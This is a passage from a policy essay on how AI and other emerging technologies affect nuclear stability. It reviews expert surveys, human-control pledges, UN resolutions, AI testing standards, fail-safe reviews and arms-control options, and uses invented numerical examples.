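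In the model of countries A and B, surveillance software could lower A's estimate of *p* by showing that B is not preparing to attack, but it could also raise *h* by finding B's mobile launchers. The "illuminate" group in Favaro's study includes both this kind of software and the small satellites that could supply its images. Her experts were optimistic about how these technologies would help the country using them, but a rival whose launchers were exposed would probably view them less favorably.

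Favaro acknowledges that scoring technologies one at a time misses such combinations, which she thinks will cause most of the disruption. Scoring them separately also makes the scores ambiguous. In the invented launcher figures, AI raised the chance of finding a launcher by 5 percentage points without new sensors and by 40 points with them. An expert scoring "AI for surveillance" could have had either situation in mind.

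Comments in the Hamburg study suggest that many experts were considering AI in combination with other capabilities. They expected AI-enabled weapons to support a disarming strike alongside other measures, and thought AI for information warfare would more likely accompany a missile strike or cyberattack than be used alone. They described AI-powered cyber operations as a possible "force multiplier", the same term Johnson uses for AI. These comments fit the view that AI is an amplifier, although the scores don't measure how large its effect would be.

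NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* describes interviews with experts about what happens when AI and other commercial technologies converge. One risk they raised was that AI, large datasets and networks could help someone attack the people responsible for nuclear security. They also saw opportunities, including more reliable warning of an attack. Interviews can capture combinations of technologies that a scoring exercise misses, but they don't provide a common scale for ranking them.

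### How much the experts could know

The panels were small, and both teams recruited largely through professional contacts. All 30 of the Hamburg experts worked in Western Europe or North America. Many of the benefits they identified came from strengthening the United States or its allies, and they tended to see Russia or China catching up as a harm. They therefore shared Kroenig's assumption that a technology's effect depends on who has it, so their answers can't independently test it.

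The choice of panel may also have favoured people who take new technology seriously. In *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability* (2021), a summary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), Favaro says that the term "emerging technologies" describes a community of experts and its literature more than a fixed set of technologies. People who consider these technologies unimportant are less likely to join that community. Favaro herself is sceptical that these technologies represent a complete break in nuclear deterrence.

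Experts' record at forecasting AI is a further reason for caution. Favaro and colleagues cite research that found that 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 were fairly accurate overall, but less accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. They also cite a study that found experts had predicted progress in AI poorly. If that pattern holds, the scores for AI are among the least reliable in either survey. The Hamburg team also suspects that asking about 2040 encouraged experts to predict that all twelve technologies would be ready by then.

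Both panels answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the British study, AI-powered cyber operations had the second-lowest feasibility score, partly because experts expected training needs and legal limits to restrict Britain's use of them. If their feasibility score had matched that of deepfakes, they would have ranked high on both impact and feasibility, like the "distort" group. The score for hypersonic missiles might now be lower, because it depended partly on whether credible defences existed, and Patriot systems in Ukraine have since intercepted missiles associated with hypersonic flight.

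### Surveys and forecasts since 2024

Experts in later surveys also see new technology as a danger, but they are less favourable to the use of AI in command than those in the Hamburg survey. None of the later surveys repeats the Hamburg questions, so differences in the answers may be due to wording.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, a 2024 forecasting study, asked for an overall probability instead of comparing technologies, so it doesn't show AI's share of the risk. Experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at about 1 per cent. This fivefold difference between two well-informed groups shows how much the estimate depends on who is surveyed.

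*Deterring or Spiralling* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) combines an expert survey with a review of Western and Chinese writing on hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons, directed energy, space technology and AI. It reports concern on both sides about how these technologies would affect strategic stability. Like the earlier studies, it groups technologies by whether they enable a first strike, disrupt command systems or protect the ability to retaliate. AI belongs to more than one group, because it could confuse an enemy's command system or take over the decision to retaliate if a country's leaders were dead.

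The most direct comparison is a survey in which APLN asked its members to rate the effect of each technology. It ran between January and March 2026. About 150 people received it and 46 gave valid answers, including former heads of government, ambassadors and generals from at least 15 countries.

| Technology | Negative or very negative | Very negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities aimed at NC3 | 91% | 52% |
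| Hypersonic missiles | 91% | 15% |
| Autonomous weapons | 74% | not given |
| AI in military decision-making | 70% | 26% |

Half of the members said they either did not know what effect quantum computing would have or expected no particular effect. The Hamburg experts had scored quantum technology and expected it to strengthen crisis stability.

Respondents to both surveys considered hypersonic and cyber weapons dangerous, but they differed about AI in command. The Hamburg experts expected it to make a crisis slightly safer, whereas most of APLN's members considered its effect negative. "Military decision-making" may suggest a machine choosing what to do, while "command and surveillance" also covers collecting and sorting information. APLN's members also come from a different region and answered more than four years later, when AI was far more capable. The surveys can't show which of these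 differences matters most.

APLN stresses that concern about cyberattacks on NC3 (91 per cent) far exceeds concern about AI in decision-making (70 per cent), but in a group of 46 the gap is ten people. The two categories also overlap, because AI can help attackers find flaws in a command network. A member who feared AI mainly for that reason would probably have counted that fear under cyber capabilities, so the survey may understate how much of the members' concern is about AI.

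## How the diagnosis changes policy

Ratings like those from APLN's members can serve as a list of priorities only if the largest cause of danger is also the one that governments can do most about. Even if cyberattacks on NC3 worry more experts than AI advisers do, governments may be able to reduce the danger more by dealing with AI advisers first.

People tend to propose measures that fit their diagnosis, and each set of measures leaves some dangers unaddressed. Those who blame AI want rules for AI, those who blame a group of technologies want limits on what those technologies do, and those who blame rivalry want treaties, hotlines or stronger forces.

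### Pledges of human control

The best-known measure aimed at AI is a single sentence from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a wider policy of keeping humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States joined them in that wording in 2022.

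The difference matters in Johnson's story of a war over Taiwan. Human leaders authorise every strike, so both governments comply with the wording of the Biden–Xi pledge even as advice from their AI systems leads them into a nuclear exchange. The French and British wording covers more, because advice informs a decision, but it doesn't specify how much a person has to do. An officer who reads an AI-written summary and forwards it is arguably "involved".

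Armed forces can therefore keep these pledges and still use AI heavily. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The association's director, Daryl Kimball, argues in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is "necessary" but "insufficient". Governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to the principle. Kimball wants a formal and ideally binding commitment, and technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop an order that came from software, but not an order that a general gave after accepting a bad AI recommendation.

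The pledges rule out some real proposals. A leader who kept the Biden–Xi promise could not install the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin described in 2024, or make the automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested on British respondents. But outsiders can't inspect the software, so a rival would have to trust that the promise was being kept.

### The votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". Because of the word "including", the demand also covers rule-based automation such as Perimeter, which avoids the problem of defining AI. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies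 affirming that systems that use AI will not start decisions about nuclear use by themselves.

The UN General Assembly passed the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. Six of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) had voted against it in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

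Washington, London and Paris opposed the Assembly's resolution even though it quotes their own policies approvingly. One possible reason is that the resolution asks for oversight of whole command systems, whereas the Biden–Xi pledge covers only the decision to fire. The resolution also presents all such measures as stopgaps until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons, and none of the three governments is about to give up its own.

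A broader resolution on military AI passed with more support, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. Britain and France did not vote against it, so they apparently objected to the nuclear text in particular. The United States, which did vote against it, had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but now feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global control of the technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The broader resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The Assembly also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

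General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, so even a unanimous vote would have had limited force. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank ORF, calls the nuclear resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The vote supports this assessment, since the resolution won support from countries that have no nuclear command systems to change.

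### Testing standards and fail-safe reviews

A government that worries more about bad advice from AI than about a runaway launch system needs rules for testing and using AI. The closest thing to an international standard is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 governments have endorsed. Those governments promise rigorous testing, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined. The first draft included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States left it out of the final version.

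Nuclear warning systems are harder to test rigorously than most software because the failures that matter are so rare. Suppose a system gives a false alarm with probability *f* each time it assesses something suspicious. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a false alarm is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *f* is below a given level, testers need enough tests without a false alarm that this chance would be only 5 per cent if *f* were at that level. The number needed is about 3 divided by the level. Showing that the system errs less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 realistic tests without a false alarm, and testers might have to repeat them after a software update.

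Fail-safe reviews look at the whole organisation instead of one program. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, defines them in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Past reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement remained central to decisions, and that engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. The initiative warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions.

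Like Shanahan, it raises concerns about AI outside NC3, and it recommends that reviewers examine the intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations that shape what leaders believe. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, made the related point at a forum in New York that governments adopting military AI have to interpret other countries' intentions and also keep track of how their own complex systems behave (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

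Reviews have a practical advantage over pledges and treaties because a government can carry one out without a rival's consent. But acting alone also limits what a review can achieve. The findings are likely to stay secret, so they do little to reassure other countries, and a country that has made its own software safe can still fear a rival's systems for hunting submarines.

### Measures matched to effects

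Favaro proposed different measures for each of the four groups of technologies in her British survey, which she summarised for APLN. For technologies that distort information, such as deepfakes and satellite jamming, she suggested better detection, new laws, public education, and satellites designed from the start to resist interference. For those that compress decision time, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-powered cyber operations, she suggested traditional arms control and a promise not to launch a strategic cyberattack first. She also wanted states to have their own reliable ways to track activity in orbit.

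She proposed limits on the number of directed-energy weapons, which could stop a nuclear attack, and a norm against putting them in space. For surveillance tools that give states a clearer view of a crisis, she proposed that nuclear-armed states commit not to target each other's NC3.

This approach suits AI in one respect, because uses of AI appear in three of the four groups and a single rule for "AI" would fit few of them. A measure against deepfakes, for example, has little in common with one against drone swarms. The proposal for the surveillance group is less satisfying, because leaving a rival's NC3 alone protects its warning satellites and its links to its forces, but not the mobile launchers that the same surveillance tools have exposed.

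Commingling also makes a promise to spare NC3 harder to secure. If American early-warning satellites help to intercept Chinese conventional missiles, a Chinese promise to spare them would protect American conventional defences and deny China a useful target in a conventional war. China would have more reason to agree if the United States moved the conventional work to separate satellites. Separation would remove much of the danger even without an agreement, but it would cost more.

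Limits on particular weapons have worked best where everyone can see a violation. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, and dozens of countries have made the same promise. These tests scatter debris that other countries can track. But the promise doesn't stop a country from owning the missiles or using them in a war. A country can also jam satellites instead, which Favaro's experts considered more feasible.

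Hypersonic weapons are harder to limit, since several powers already have them and some carry conventional warheads that their owners want for non-nuclear wars. Anti-submarine warfare is harder still. During the Cold War, arms control advocates proposed closing areas of ocean to anti-submarine forces so that missile submarines could patrol there safely. The superpowers never agreed on any such areas, and a navy that hunts missile submarines also needs to hunt submarines that attack ships.

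An agenda that covers every destabilising technology could be too wide to negotiate. If governments had to accept all six parts of a package, and each part had an independent 70 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance of success would be only 12 per cent. But a wide agenda also allows trades. Russia might accept limits on its hypersonic missiles in return for limits on American missile defence, even if it would refuse a deal on hypersonic missiles alone. Whether a wide agenda is better therefore depends on whether the added parts make such trades possible or just give governments more reasons to refuse.

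### Measures aimed at the rivalry

People who trace the danger to political rivalry disagree among themselves about the remedy more than the other groups do. Kroenig wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead militarily, while supporters of arms control want the rivals to accept mutual limits.

New START shows what mutual limits could do. Until the treaty expired in February 2026, it allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and for most of that time inspectors from each country checked the other's bases. It also covered one emerging technology, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle, without naming it, because Avangard rides on a long-range missile that the treaty counted like any other. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in 2019. The treaty did not cover cyber weapons, conventional drones or the software behind surveillance, any of which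 could threaten the forces it limited.

According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up were key obstacles to extending the treaty. The centre doubts that Cold War arms control can work among three nuclear peers. One difficulty is that the three countries may have incompatible goals. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, while Russia and China each want as many as the United States. If *U*, *R* and *C* are the sizes of the three arsenals, then *U* = *R* + *C*, *R* = *U* and *C* = *U*, so *U* = 2*U*, which is true only if all three are zero. Any agreement that let them keep nuclear weapons would therefore require at least one government to accept fewer than it wants.

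Most nuclear powers are strengthening their arsenals and defences rather than accepting limits. Perry World House lists the Golden Dome missile defence that President Trump announced in January 2025 and President Macron's decision in March 2026 to enlarge France's arsenal. A working missile defence may protect the country that builds it, but it may also make a rival fear that its own retaliation would fail. Russia appears to have developed its Poseidon drone partly because of that fear.

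Hotlines are a cheaper way to reduce the fear of attack, but they work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Better relations would reduce many of these dangers, but not all. In January 1995, when Russia and the West were on unusually good terms, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was reportedly activated for the first time. Trust between the governments may have helped the incident end harmlessly, but it did not prevent the false alarm.

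### AI at the treaty conferences of 2026

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its members usually review it every five years. In *Remaining relevant*, Williams (2020) argued that members had to address emerging technologies or see the treaty become irrelevant. She wrote that they had not done so because other disputes such as the breakdown of arms control took up their attention, many were reluctant to discuss non-nuclear weapons under the treaty, and the treaty's procedures adapt slowly.

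Six years later, the 2026 NPT review conference still "failed to address the nexus" between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). It ended in May without a consensus document, the third review conference in a row to do so. Perry World House reports that the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and members still could not agree. Members who could not agree on those principles were unlikely to agree on anything newer, so the failure to address AI is only weak evidence that AI is unusually hard to negotiate.

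Supporters of the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons had less trouble agreeing. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI and other new technologies in nuclear command. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that 75 countries have committed to the treaty. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so, as with the General Assembly vote, agreement came from governments that had nothing to give up.

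### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Diagnosis it assumes | A risk it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control over nuclear use | AI is a cause | New sensors find a submarine |
| AI testing standards and fail-safe reviews | AI is a cause | A rival fears a disarming strike |
| Ban on destructive anti-satellite tests | A group of technologies | Jamming or hacking of satellites |
| Limits on hypersonic missiles | A group of technologies | A false alarm from faulty software |
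| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Commingling | Surveillance exposes mobile launchers |
| Treaty limits on warheads and missiles | Rivalry | Non-nuclear weapons threaten nuclear forces |
| Hotlines | Rivalry and mutual fear | A leader who wants to escalate |
| Military advantage | An aggressive rival | The rival's fear of being disarmed |

Submarines are the clearest case of a mismatch between policy and risk. If a network of sensors exposed a country's missile submarines, its leaders might adopt launch on warning or disperse their weapons in a panic, even with humans in full control of each decision.

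### A cause is not always the best point of control

All the measures in the table target something that people call a cause. A useful point of control is anything that governments are able and willing to change and that would reduce the danger if changed, whether or not people call it a cause. In Mackie's example of the house fire, the experts blamed the short-circuit. Nobody would say that the missing sprinkler started the fire, but a sprinkler would have stopped it, as well as a fire that began with the oil stove.

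Leaders would face less time pressure, whether from AI, hypersonic missiles or some future weapon, if they were prepared to wait until an attack landed before responding. In the earlier invented example, they needed 10 minutes to check a warning, and banning only hypersonic missiles or only AI-paced combat would not have given them enough time. But they were short of time only because they thought they had to respond before the missiles landed. If they had been prepared to wait, two minutes of warning would have done as well as fifteen. Kimball recommends something close to this when he urges nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation.

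Waiting is riskier for a country that might lose its whole arsenal in a first strike. If AI made hidden forces easier to find, more countries would be in that position, so this measure depends partly on how AI changes surveillance.

When technologies produce an effect only together, governments can choose which one to restrict. In the invented launcher figures, removing either the AI or the new sensors would undo most of the joint effect. The sensors contributed slightly more to that effect, and limits on them are easier to check because other countries can observe satellites but not software. But governments also use satellites to verify treaties and to reassure themselves that no attack is coming, so limiting satellites would sacrifice those benefits.

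The chance of an agreement matters as much as the size of the cause. Suppose that removing AI from nuclear decisions entirely would cut the yearly risk of nuclear war by 10 per cent, and that removing hypersonic missiles would cut it by 40 per cent. An AI agreement that achieved a third of the possible reduction, with a 60 per cent chance of success, would cut the risk by an expected 10 × ⅓ × 0.6, or 2 per cent. A missile treaty that achieved half, with a 5 per cent chance, would cut it by an expected 40 × ½ × 0.05, or 1 per cent. In this example, AI is the better target even though it is a quarter as large a cause as the missiles.

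The result depends heavily on what the agreement achieves. If it only prohibited something that no government was planning, it might achieve a twentieth of the possible reduction instead of a third. Its expected value would then be 0.3 per cent, less than a third of the unlikely missile treaty's.

### Whether AI is easier to agree on

Perry World House suggested in November 2026 that there might be more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other areas of AI or nuclear policy. Concern about AI has already produced some cooperation, and the centre hopes nuclear risk reduction can "piggyback" on it.

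The Biden–Xi pledge supports this. China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later it agreed to the sentence on AI.

Perry World House considers two common objections to an agreement on AI overstated: that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last, and that private companies control it. It argues that what matters is how fast armed forces can adopt AI, and they are slow enough that an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will still be developing for years. Companies also publish some of their standards and testing practices, so negotiators could refer to these without revealing military secrets. The argument about slow adoption is stronger for software built into warning systems than for language models, which an analyst could start using without any procurement programme.

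However, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a diluted agreement that left open whether future rules would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

Governments seem to find it easy to agree on AI mainly where they would have to give up little, which helps reconcile these outcomes. Armed forces want autonomous weapons and are already using early versions of them, whereas few leaders want a machine to decide on nuclear war. Perry World House notes that governments have found that scenario relatively easy to disavow, though they have not yet formally committed to renouncing it.

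Such agreements can still be useful. A promise that requires no sacrifice today could matter in a crisis ten years from now, when a frightened government is considering a system like Perimeter. It also gives officials a reason to meet, and a first conversation about what "human control" means could lead to harder ones about AI in warning and intelligence. The danger is that governments stop at the pledge. Talks between Washington and Beijing about testing, or about the information that AI supplies to leaders, would be a better sign of progress than another statement about who controls a launch.

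### The cost of blaming AI too much or too little

Blaming AI too much can lead a government to reject useful software. We can get an idea of the harm by adding a third policy, in which officers stay wary of the AI system, to the earlier invented example of a warning system.

| Policy | False alarms per decade | Share that officers catch | How often one reaches the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI from warning | 10 | 95% | Once in 20 years |
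| Adopt AI and trust it | 2 | 50% | Once in 10 years |
| Adopt AI and keep officers wary | 2 | 95% | Once in 100 years |

The ban is better than careless adoption but much worse than careful adoption. In this example, the outcome depends on how much the officers trust the system, which a government can influence through training and exercises. It is uncertain whether any training could keep people that wary of a system that is nearly always right, and the experiments on automation bias are not encouraging.

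Too much attention to AI also draws effort away from older problems, a complaint Wan made about the debate over entanglement. A government could sign a human-control pledge, announce that it had dealt with the nuclear risks of new technology, and keep using the same satellites for conventional and nuclear operations. It could also avoid a rule about AI by calling its software "automation".

Blaming AI too little creates a different problem, because it delays the response. A government that treats AI as a routine upgrade may buy it through ordinary procurement, test it as it would a radio, and discover its weaknesses in a crisis. Inspections under missile treaties would not reveal the mistake, because inspectors count launchers and do not check the advice that leaders receive from AI. Armed forces also resist giving up a technology once they depend on it.

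The superpowers made this mistake with multiple-warhead missiles. When their first talks on limiting strategic arms began in 1969, the United States was still testing them and the Soviet Union was further behind, so the two governments could have tried to ban them before either had deployed any. But the United States valued its lead, and the 1972 agreements did not restrict multiple warheads. By the late 1970s both countries had large numbers of these missiles in silos, where they were most destabilising. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully. A 1993 treaty would have removed such missiles from silos, but it never came into force.
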